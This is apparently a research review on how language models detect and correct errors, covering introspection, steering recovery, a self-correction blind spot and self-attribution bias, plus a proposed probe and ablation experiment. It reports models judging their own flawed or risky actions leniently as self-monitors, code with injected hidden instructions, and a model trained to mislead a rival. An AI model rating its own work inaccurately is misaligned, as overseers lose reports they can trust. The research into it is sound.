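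The content of the inserted text also matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question about inserted harmful answers that the models would normally have refused to give. The models said they had intended about a quarter of these answers, and the study found that they disowned the rest mainly through signals related to refusal.

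Two other studies question a different experiment in Lindsey's paper, in which models had to detect a concept injected into their hidden states. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Claude models in public use raised no false alarms in 100 trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often labelled these prompts as injections. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

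Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that a concept had been injected even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common words such as "apple". Neither study tested inserted words, but both make it more plausible that a model labels a word as unintended because it detects something unusual about the word, without identifying what went wrong.

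### Recovering in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that interrupt themselves while still writing, rather than models asked afterwards about an inserted word. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered the models towards unrelated topics at every token. They chose the topics using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects.

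In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It first told the reader to stand with their feet together and count the "zaps" they felt. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still active.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. In the four smaller models, successful recoveries stayed below 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering. When Llama-3.3-70B was instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, its restarts rose to 31.7% and its successful recoveries to 14.8%.

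McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in restarting. They compared answers paired with the right questions with the same answers shuffled among other questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Ablating all 26 reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, but barely changed the quality of the first attempt. When they ablated random features with similar activity instead, the rate of successful recoveries was 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate.

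These features contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happened without them. Only about half of them were more active when the answer was off topic, and ablating either half reduced recoveries on a new set of questions, so the features don't simply detect off-topic text.

A further test suggests that the model notices the problem by reading its text. McKenzie and colleagues placed the beginnings of steered answers in the model's turn and let it continue without steering. The off-topic text alone was enough to make it restart in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same requests. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

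Surprisal could help explain why the unsteered model restarted more often. Steering makes words about body positions more probable, so these words would have lower surprisal for the steered model than for the unsteered one. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and steering may also make it harder for the model to produce a correction.

Reading on-topic text doesn't fully explain how the model stays on topic after restarting. Under steering, the model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no text to build on, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after a natural correction. The wording of the correction may guide the model especially strongly, or some internal process may be counteracting the steering.

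### A direction that triggers backtracking

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often stop and try another approach without any steering. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this backtracking in a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked in 300 pieces of reasoning. They averaged the model's hidden states from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before those points and subtracted the average across all the reasoning.

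This direction was similar whether calculated from the reasoning model or from the original Llama model reading the same text, with a cosine of about 0.74 between the two versions. Steering the reasoning model along either version made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither made the original model backtrack. Training for reasoning therefore seems to have repurposed something the original model already represented. The direction didn't work simply by making the word "wait" more probable.

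The evidence doesn't support calling this direction an error signal. A model may also backtrack to explore an alternative when nothing is wrong. The direction was active through much of the reasoning and didn't reliably indicate when the model would backtrack. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the hidden states also produced more "waits", though fewer than adding their direction did, so a general sense that something is wrong could contribute to backtracking. The direction was also active in the original model while it read text that another model had written, so it doesn't depend on the model having made a mistake.

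### Departure from expectation is not the same as error

A detector that measured only surprise would behave as follows:

| | Word the model expected | Word the model did not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word | No signal | False alarm |
| Wrong word | Missed error | Detected error |

The tests with inserted text mostly concern the right-hand column, and often they had no correct answer. For example, a painting can bring any word to mind, and neither haggis nor a taste for big-budget games is a mistake. These tests show that models can detect departures from what they would have written, but not that they detect errors. McKenzie and colleagues come closer to testing error detection, because advice to calculate probability by counting "zaps" is plainly wrong. But steering also made that advice unlike anything the model would normally write, and they selected the 26 features by relevance,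 not correctness.

In people, the two comparisons usually agree. Someone who knows the rule and presses the wrong key has departed from both their intention and the correct response. A model comes closest to this when an unlucky draw selects a word to which it had assigned a low probability. An inserted word is more like the virtual hand in the experiment by Padrao and colleagues, which moved the wrong way without producing an ERN.

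A wrong greedy answer usually matches what the model was going to say, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. A mismatch therefore can't explain why Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong greedy answers.

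## Does a model judge the same error more leniently when it appears as its own?

Language models often correct an error in a user's message but fail to correct the same error in their own turn. They also tend to rate code and actions more favourably when these are presented as their own. The evidence on correction comes mostly from errors that were inserted rather than made by the model, while the lenient ratings are strongest for work the model did produce. Both effects can occur even when the model knows enough to recognise the error.

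### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, revised 2026), Tsui gave models a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. The model wrote a new reply if the error was in the user's message, but if the error was in the model's own turn, it continued that turn from where the text ended.

The errors came from three sources. Tsui wrote simple wrong answers to 286 trivial questions, had GPT-4.1 insert reasoning errors into solutions to 1,313 GSM8K problems, and collected 448 wrong solutions that language models had written to harder mathematics problems. A model succeeded if it ended with the right answer. Tsui's measure, the self-correction blind spot, compares the model's accuracy in the two conditions:

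$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 97.4% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's turn and on 65.5% when the error was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 0.33. A blind spot of 0 would mean that the error's position made no difference, and 1 would mean that the model never recovered from errors in its own turn.

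Across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. On GSM8K, these models recovered from an average of 88% of the errors in the user's turn but only 18% of the errors in their own turn. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the questions and errors were the same.

The two conditions differ in whether the model has to respond, as well as in who seems to have made the error. The model has to reply to a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, it can simply stop, and nobody has asked it to check anything. A model that stops has failed to reconsider the error, but it hasn't necessarily judged the error acceptable. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation.

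In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model in every condition to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the wrong step as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the step in at least one of these forms significantly raised the share of errors that the model explicitly rejected, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

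Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which could itself draw attention to the claim, raised the rate by only 7 points. Presenting it as memory added about 47 more. Some of that second increase came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the rate was 17% with no repetition, 40% when the repeated claim had plain tags around it, and 70% when it appeared as system memory.

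These increases don't show how often models overlook errors in general, because Chen and colleagues used 30 problems per combination, all chosen because the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted. They also counted only explicit rejections, and the models often recomputed the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. The label may therefore affect what a model says about an error more than whether it can still reach the right answer.

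### Getting models to correct the error

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot Tsui measured by an average of 89.3%. On GSM8K, accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn rose from 18% to 80%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors when prompted to reconsider. However, every test case contained an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

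Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train models as assistants. In several common training sets, the typical example contains none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two sets of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 of these words in one set and 170 in the other.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 pieces of text from reasoning models. Its blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the training text wasn't about mathematics. Part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on errors in the user's turn, which is the denominator in the formula. On GSM8K, that accuracy fell from 65% to 56%, while accuracy on errors in the model's turn rose from 2% to 36%. The blind spot there fell from 97% to 35%, but it would have been about 44% if accuracy on errors in the user's turn had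 stayed the same.

Tsui also looked for the effect of conversational role in the hidden states, which depend on the turn markers as well as the wording. Tsui took the hidden state at the last token of each error and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

Subtracting this role direction from the layer-13 hidden state at that token should make the error look more like part of a user's message. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at the strongest setting.

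| Model | Error in model's turn | With steering | With a random direction | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 31% | 3% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 61% | 19% | 90% |

Steering restored much of the missing correction, but not all of it. The direction calculated from GSM8K also worked on the other two datasets, except with Qwen on the trivial questions, where little correction was missing. At this steering strength, the Llama model occasionally wrote the marker that opens the model's turn before correcting the error, as if its earlier text had been a user's message.

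The word "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along the role direction, so a model can start correcting itself without treating its text as someone else's. This supports the idea that leniency towards its own work does not fully explain the blind spot, and that part of the problem is that the model fails to recheck what it wrote.

### What happens with the model's own errors?

The 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own. Tsui also collected wrong answers that three small models had given to mathematics and factual questions, and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy in the model's turn is zero by definition.

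Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on how often a model had the knowledge to catch its own error. In some of the successes, the model may have solved the problem on a second attempt without detecting the error. In the other 89% to 96% of cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have recognised the error without finding the right answer.

Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65% of the GSM8K errors inserted in the user's turn, but from only 10% of its own errors on a collection of mathematics problems. That collection included competition problems, but excluding its two hardest sources raised the figure only to 12%. A model can often solve the problems used for inserted errors, whereas its own errors come from problems it got wrong.

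The errors that more accurate models still make may be harder for them to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that answered 94% of questions correctly fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8%. Detecting more errors also did not always mean fixing more of them. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, while a Claude model detected only 10.1% but fixed 29.1%.

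Models can be good at correcting work they know is their own when it is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside help. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, which is hard to solve but easy to check by substituting the values. Reconsidering removed an average of 66% of the errors, and at most 2.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. These results don't measure leniency, because the models never saw the same answers attributed to a user.

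### Rating finished work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested leniency more directly by asking ten models to rate code and actions, mostly ones that the models had produced themselves. They presented the same work in three ways:

- **New conversation:** The work appears in a user's message.
- **Previous turn:** The work appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
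- **Same turn:** The model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

Models often rated the same work as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, the researchers hid instructions in code files to induce security flaws and kept the code changes in which a model had followed them. Models were five times as likely to approve a change when it was presented as their own. In a simulation with access to company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it appeared to have leaked the document itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

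The software's tests determined which code changes worked. In a new conversation, the model's correctness ratings separated working from failing changes with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn. A random failing change therefore received a higher rating than a random working one about 11% of the time in the same turn, compared with 1% in a new conversation.

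AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing code than for working code, which made the two harder to tell apart. Adding the same amount to every rating would have left AUROC unchanged. The scale could partly explain the difference, because working code already rated near 10 has little room to rise. But missing knowledge can't explain the change, since the ratings were nearly perfect when the same code appeared in a new conversation.

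### Does it matter who wrote the work?

Khullar and colleagues report that the effect is strongest when a model rates its own work. With work from another source, the AUROC for code correctness stayed at 0.99 in both of the formats that presented the code as the model's own. However, according to the figure's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code. GPT-5 supplied the ratings of "its own" code, and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the ratings of "another model's". Since only the judge differed, Claude may just be less sensitive to the format. In the main text, however, Khullar and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in both cases.

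Better evidence comes from tests that paired many judges with many authors. The gap between judging work in a new conversation and judging it in the model's own turn was generally largest when the judge had written the work, which is hard to attribute to one unusually lenient judge. However, according to an appendix, judges were told that another model had written the work. It is unclear whether this applied only to other models' work. If it did, the stated author changed along with the real one.

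The results are mixed for supplied work, which the model didn't produce. When essays on ethical questions appeared as the model's own, three of the ten models rated them as less harmful and seven rated them as more harmful. But models underestimated the risk of supplied actions in a set of computer-use scenarios, such as responding to a phishing email. Presenting supplied work as the model's own can therefore shift its judgement, but the direction is less predictable.

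### The effect of naming the author

Simply telling a model who wrote something had little effect in these tests. When the code appeared in a user's message, average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the same model, another model or no author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to find the opposite. They had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate the sets on a seven-point scale. The models didn't write any of the elements, so they couldn't recognise their own writing style. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of attributing it to another language model raised the average rating by 0.43 points. Which model had actually chosen the set made no detectable difference.

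The two effects are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call their effect small because placing the work in the model's own turn changed the ratings much more. Labels may also matter more for stories, where no test can show that a rating is wrong. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

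### Why does reasoning help in one test but not the other?

Reasoning models show little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning recovered from 92% of the GSM8K errors in its own turn and 89% of those in the user's. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. For errors in its own turn, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 12% accuracy without reasoning and 84% with it.

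Yet Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated the risk of code didn't consistently make it less lenient. Longer reasoning did reduce its leniency in some cases, and they suggest this was because the extra text made the conversation less like one the model would have produced.

These results can both be right because the tests require different things of the model. In Tsui's test, a model has to recheck an answer without being asked to, which reasoning models have learned to do as they write. Khullar explicitly asks models for a judgement, so a habit of rechecking helps less. The remaining problem is how severely the model judges what it finds, and thinking for longer doesn't necessarily change that.

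The comparisons also differ. Tsui compared models with and without reasoning on inserted errors in problems with definite answers, while Khullar and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in a model that rated the risk of its own code. Nobody has run both tests on the same models and errors. Reasoning training seems to help models reconsider an answer, but it does not guarantee that they will judge their finished work fairly.

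### Does reviewing in a fresh context help?

If a conversation makes a model lenient, the obvious remedy is to start a new one. Khullar and colleagues found a higher AUROC in new conversations, which suggests that this works when a model judges its own code.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found weaker support. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the documents under several conditions. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of real errors a review finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

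| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| First review in the original session | The work and the conversation that produced it | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review in that session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both. Song later excluded one run of the single review because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, so the model might not have produced them.

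A difference in language makes even the clear result harder to interpret. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original session but in English in the new one. English may have helped the model find errors, but the scoring software compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

The planted errors may also explain why the new session helped so little. Khullar's results suggest that models are most lenient towards their own work, but Song's study used planted errors. A reviewer might find these about as easily in the original session as in a new one because they don't fit what the model had been writing. Testing this would require errors that Claude made itself.

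A fresh session also leaves the model with the same knowledge. A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared pairs of reviews. Two new sessions with Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one with Claude and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

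### Missing knowledge, role and likeness

A model might accept its own error because it doesn't know better, because the error is in its own turn, or because the text is like what it would write anyway. Each cause, acting alone, would predict a different result if researchers moved the error or replaced it:

| Cause | Move the model's own error to the user's turn | Replace it with an equally detectable error that the model would rarely write |
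|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No change | No change |
| Conversational role | Stricter judgement | No change |
| Likeness to the model's own text | No change | Stricter judgement |

Role clearly matters for inserted errors, since both Tsui and Chen et al. changed the models' responses by changing the role and keeping the error's wording the same. Many of the models' own errors in Tsui's data probably came from missing knowledge, since moving those errors to the user's turn seldom led to the right answer.

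The evidence on likeness is less consistent. In Chae and colleagues' study, likeness in content was apparently not enough to make judges favour their own selections. The ten models had recognisable preferences among story elements, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time. But without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that rated nearly everything similarly.

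Similar wording may matter more. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped outputs by perplexity, which is low for text the model predicts well. In the most predictable quarter, judges still favoured their own work on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no preference), but on health questions the ratio was only 1.03. Predictability therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the preference on coding, although a judge's own outputs could still be the most predictable within that quarter. The preference on coding was stronger, at 1.88, when the judge recognised the work as its own.

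Khullar and colleagues found that moving the work into the model's turn had the largest effect when the model had written it. None of the three causes alone would produce this pattern. Missing knowledge and likeness would have the same effect in either turn, and role would have the same effect whoever wrote the work. The result suggests that role and likeness act together.

The same token sequence produces the same hidden states whoever wrote it, so real authorship can affect the rating only through the text and its context. A model may be most lenient when text appears in its own turn and also resembles what it would have written. Khullar and colleagues didn't measure the probability each judge assigned to the code, so this explanation is untested.

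## What experiment would tell the two kinds of detection apart?

Most studies so far have changed several things at once. For example, when Gemma rejected supplied wrong answers more often than its own, the supplied answers also differed in plausibility, in whether Gemma could answer the question correctly, and possibly in their label. An experiment could separate these causes by varying one at a time. The design described here is a proposal based on the evidence. Researchers have run parts of it, but no published study seems to have run all of it.

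### Three factors

The model answers factual questions in one short sentence each, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Researchers then prepare versions of each answer that differ in truth, source and conversational role. Truth and source give six kinds of answer:

| Source | Correct version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | An answer it got right | An answer it got wrong |
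| Another model | That model's right answer | That model's wrong answer |
| Edited | The model's wrong answer, with the correct key word substituted | The model's right answer, with a wrong key word substituted |

Each of the six kinds of text appears once in the model's turn and once in the user's, which makes 12 conditions. Full sentences are useful because an edit changes only the key word, while another model's answer can differ in style throughout.

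Sometimes the other model will write exactly the same sentence. If both copies are in the same role, the hidden states should match apart from rounding. Kumaran and colleagues assumed this when they pasted Gemma's answers back into a prompt. These duplicates can't reveal an effect of source, but they are a good test of the software, since a mismatch beyond rounding would mean that the two conversations differ somewhere.

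The user then asks the model to check the answer, using the same words in both roles. Tsui's test lacked this step, so a model could stop after an error in its own turn. The label on the answer must also be the same in both roles, which may not have been the case in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*.

### Sorting the model's own errors

The model's own errors need to be sorted into slips and false beliefs, because the two should leave different evidence. Tan and colleagues required 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 to all agree with the greedy answer, but this rule lets some inconsistent errors through. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten would still pass about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). With 50 samples, it would pass about 0.5% of the time.

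A slip has to come from a question that the model reliably gets right. Some slips occur when random sampling picks a low-probability answer. Others occur under greedy decoding, when something in the prompt makes the wrong answer the most probable. At the rates that Simhi and colleagues found (4% to 24%), 5,000 questions that the model can answer would yield between 200 and 1,200 slips. With 200 slips and 200 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the experiment could detect a large failure of transfer but not a small one.

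The correct answers should come from the same altered prompts, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. Questions that the model gets right only some of the time should go in a separate group.

### Two edits

The typing experiment by Logan and Crump inserted errors into correct words and silently corrected real ones. The same two edits would separate three signals that a model might have:

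- **Falsehood:** the answer in the text conflicts with what the model has learned.
- **Departure:** the answer in the text is not the one the model was going to give.
- **Faulty choice:** the model was about to give a wrong answer, whatever the text now contains.

For a greedy slip and a greedy correct answer, they would respond as follows:

| Version of the answer | Falsehood | Departure | Faulty choice |
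|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, unchanged | No | No | No |
| Correct answer replaced with a wrong one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong answer, unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong answer replaced with the correct one | No | Yes | Yes |

A test that used only the top two rows couldn't distinguish falsehood from departure, because every wrong answer in it would also be a departure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this kind of overlap can mislead. Models played a game in which they had to tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies couldn't separate the true value from the required answer, because the two always agreed. When tested on conversations with rivals, using a Gemma model trained with rewards to mislead them, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of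 conversation reached 1.000, so the true value could still be read from the model. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

With all four versions, simple subtraction separates falsehood from departure. Let *C* and *W* be a detector's average scores for unchanged correct and wrong answers, and let *C→W* and *W→C* be its scores after the edits:

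$$\text{falsehood} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(C{\to}W - C) + (W - W{\to}C)\big]$$

$$\text{departure} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(C{\to}W - C) + (W{\to}C - W)\big]$$

Suppose the scores are 0.1 for *C*, 0.9 for *C→W*, 0.6 for *W* and 0.3 for *W→C*. The score then rises by 0.8 from *C* to *C→W* and falls by 0.3 from *W* to *W→C*. The effect of falsehood is half the sum of these two changes, or 0.55, and the effect of departure is half their difference, or 0.25. Someone who made only the first edit would attribute the whole rise of 0.8 to falsehood. Each change is measured between two answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. Measuring the effect of faulty choice means comparing *W* and *W→C* with *C* and *C→W*, which answer different questions, so that estimate needs a separate control for difficulty.

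The substituted words should be about equally probable in both edits. When the model makes a mistake under greedy decoding, the correct answer will often be the second most probable one. The wrong word inserted into a correct answer should then also be the second most probable, rather than an unlikely word like "Nairobi".

The table applies only to greedy slips. After an unlucky draw, the correct answer is the one the model already favoured, so restoring it doesn't depart from what the model was likely to write. The edit also can't separate the two kinds of detection when the model holds a false belief. If it has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, "Canberra" both conflicts with what it learned and departs from what it was going to write, so detectors of falsehood and of departure would both respond. Self-consistent errors are still worth testing, because a detector that flags the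 wrong answer and accepts the correction must be using something other than the model's apparent belief.

Researchers could also change what the model expects without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injecting the concept of an inserted word into Claude's activations before the word appeared made Claude more likely to accept the word as intended. If researchers replace a model's wrong answer with the correct one, "Canberra", injecting that concept beforehand should weaken a signal that detects departures from what the model expected. A signal that detects falsehoods should stay off either way, because the answer is true.

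### Three points of measurement

The first reading comes from the last token before the key word. The edited and unedited versions share the text up to this point, so within one role their hidden states are identical. A signal here can predict the model's answer, but it can't respond to the edit. Sun and colleagues could read from this position both the digit a model was about to write and the correct digit, so the information needed for a prediction can be present.

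The next reading is from the key word's last token. Steering there changed Gemma's stated confidence, but steering at the answer's first token did not. Kumaran and colleagues still left the last answer token out of most of their tests, because its hidden state contains both the answer and any evaluation of it.

A third reading, taken at the line break after the sentence, avoids much of that problem. It also comes before the request to check the answer, so the request can't have influenced it.

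### Three hypotheses

The model might have one signal that responds to any wrong answer it reads, or separate signals for its own errors and for false statements from elsewhere. It might also have a shared signal but act on it less readily when the answer is in its own turn. In the table, the errors are either mistakes the model makes under greedy decoding or equally plausible errors supplied to it. Any separate signal for the model's own errors is assumed to come from its having chosen the wrong answer.

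| Test | One shared signal | Separate signals | Shared signal, use depends on role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on own errors, test on supplied ones | Works | Fails | Works |
| Train a probe on supplied errors, test on own ones | Works | Fails | Works |
| Timing | Starts at the key word for both kinds of error | Can start before the key word for own errors, and at it for supplied ones | Same in both roles until the model forms its verdict |
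| Replace a correct answer with a wrong one | Signal appears | Only the signal for supplied errors appears | Signal appears, but the model rejects the answer less often in its own turn |
| Replace a wrong answer with the correct one | Signal disappears | Signal for own errors remains | Signal disappears in both roles |
| Ablation | Removing the signal harms detection of both kinds | Removing each signal harms detection of one kind | Removing the signal harms both, while removing the role direction changes verdicts but not probe scores |

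If the separate signal came from departure instead, it would appear after both edits and miss the greedy errors that the model left in its text. A model could use it to detect that somebody had changed its answer, but it would be unreliable for detecting the model's own mistakes.

The role direction in the last row is the one Tsui subtracted to make models correct errors in their own turn. Tsui measured corrections, but the hypothesis also predicts that a probe's error scores stay the same during that steering.

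### Reading a table of transfer scores

Testing transfer in both directions gives four AUROCs. These are invented:

| Probe trained on | Tested on own errors | Tested on supplied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Supplied errors | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Scores within each column of the table are the easiest to compare because they come from the same test set. When tested on the model's own errors, a probe trained on supplied errors does much worse than one trained on the model's own errors (0.59 against 0.76). Taken alone, this looks like evidence that the two kinds of error produce separate signals.

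In fact, the numbers come from an imaginary model with only one error signal. Its hidden states have two numbers, each with random variation of one standard deviation. Every error shifts the first number by one standard deviation. Supplied errors also shift the second number by three, because they are surprising. Subtracting the averages gives the two probes:

$$\theta_{\text{own}} = (1, 0), \qquad \theta_{\text{supplied}} = (1, 3)$$

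The probe trained on supplied errors relies mostly on surprise. Surprise doesn't help identify the model's own errors, so its random variation obscures the shared signal when the probe is tested on them. The probe trained on the model's own errors uses only the shared signal and works equally well on both kinds. A failure in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model detects the two kinds differently, because the probe may have learned an easier cue that exists in only one set of errors.

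Real probes can also transfer much better in one direction than the other. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on trivia answers had an AUROC of only 0.587 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on the sentence task reached 0.934 on trivia, higher than its 0.868 on its own task. A researcher who had run only the first test might have concluded that the two tasks had nothing in common.

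As that example shows, a probe trained on a different kind of data can outperform one trained on the kind being tested. Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on plain factual statements generally did better on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than probes trained on those questions.

An AUROC far below 0.5 still means that the hidden states contain information about errors. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.10, for example, reversing its scores would give 0.90. But we may not be able to tell from the training data which property the probe is tracking.

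If probes trained on each kind of error failed on the other, separate signals would become more likely, but each probe might only have learned a misleading cue specific to its own errors. Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared truth direction, since a probe trained on all their datasets did well on all of them. But a probe trained on both kinds of error can also succeed by adding two separate signals together, as they note, so probes alone can't settle the question.

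### Why two ablations are better than one

If ablating one direction makes a model worse at rejecting its own errors but still able to reject errors supplied to it, the direction might be specific to the model's own errors. But those errors also seem harder to reject, so slight general damage to the model could affect them first.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) is an example of this ambiguity. The study used the Stroop task, in which a model has to name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself. Hu removed a group of internal features linked to conflict between the two. Errors on conflicting words that followed matching ones rose from 17.5% to 59.2%, while errors on matching words barely changed. The features may well help the model handle conflict, but damage to its colour naming would produce the same pattern, because the model can get matching words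 right by reading them. After the features were removed, the model also sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests some broader disruption.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence. It requires two ablations, each of which harms one ability and spares the other. In this invented example, the numbers are d′:

| Condition | Detecting own errors | Detecting supplied errors |
|---|---|---|
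| No ablation | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Remove direction A | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Remove direction B | 0.5 | 2.5 |

General damage can't easily explain this result. If removing B impaired detection of the model's own errors only because those errors are harder to detect, then removing A, which does serious damage elsewhere, should have impaired it too. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much disruption to expect from any ablation.

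Even a double dissociation might be caused by something other than who wrote the answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied answers that 12 models had generated themselves, and still found two routes by which information about truth reaches a model's hidden states. They blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, which changed a probe's prediction considerably for some answers but made almost no difference for others. For the second group, the prediction also stayed much the same when the model read the answer without any question. The models were more accurate on the first group, which tended to concern better-known subjects.

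Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by whether blocking attention changed the probe's prediction, so part of this division is true by definition. They also swapped the question's key words in a separate test, which supported the division. If the division holds, a badly matched experiment could produce a false double dissociation. The model's own errors would mostly concern obscure facts and use one route, while supplied errors would often concern familiar facts and use the other. Blocking each route would then impair detection in a different group, even if the model treated its own text and other people's alike. Both groups should therefore contain the same mixture of known and unknown facts.

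An ablation that has no effect can also mislead. Gemma's evaluation was available at both the last token of the answer and the line break, so an ablation should cover both tokens before anyone concludes that a signal is unnecessary.

A probe may also find a direction that the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues steered a Llama model on factual questions, directions specific to one kind of truth mostly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while a direction that detected many kinds of truth reduced that preference. The effects were small, at +0.05 and −0.07 in log-probability, but they show why the experiment should record the model's verdicts as well as the probes' accuracy.

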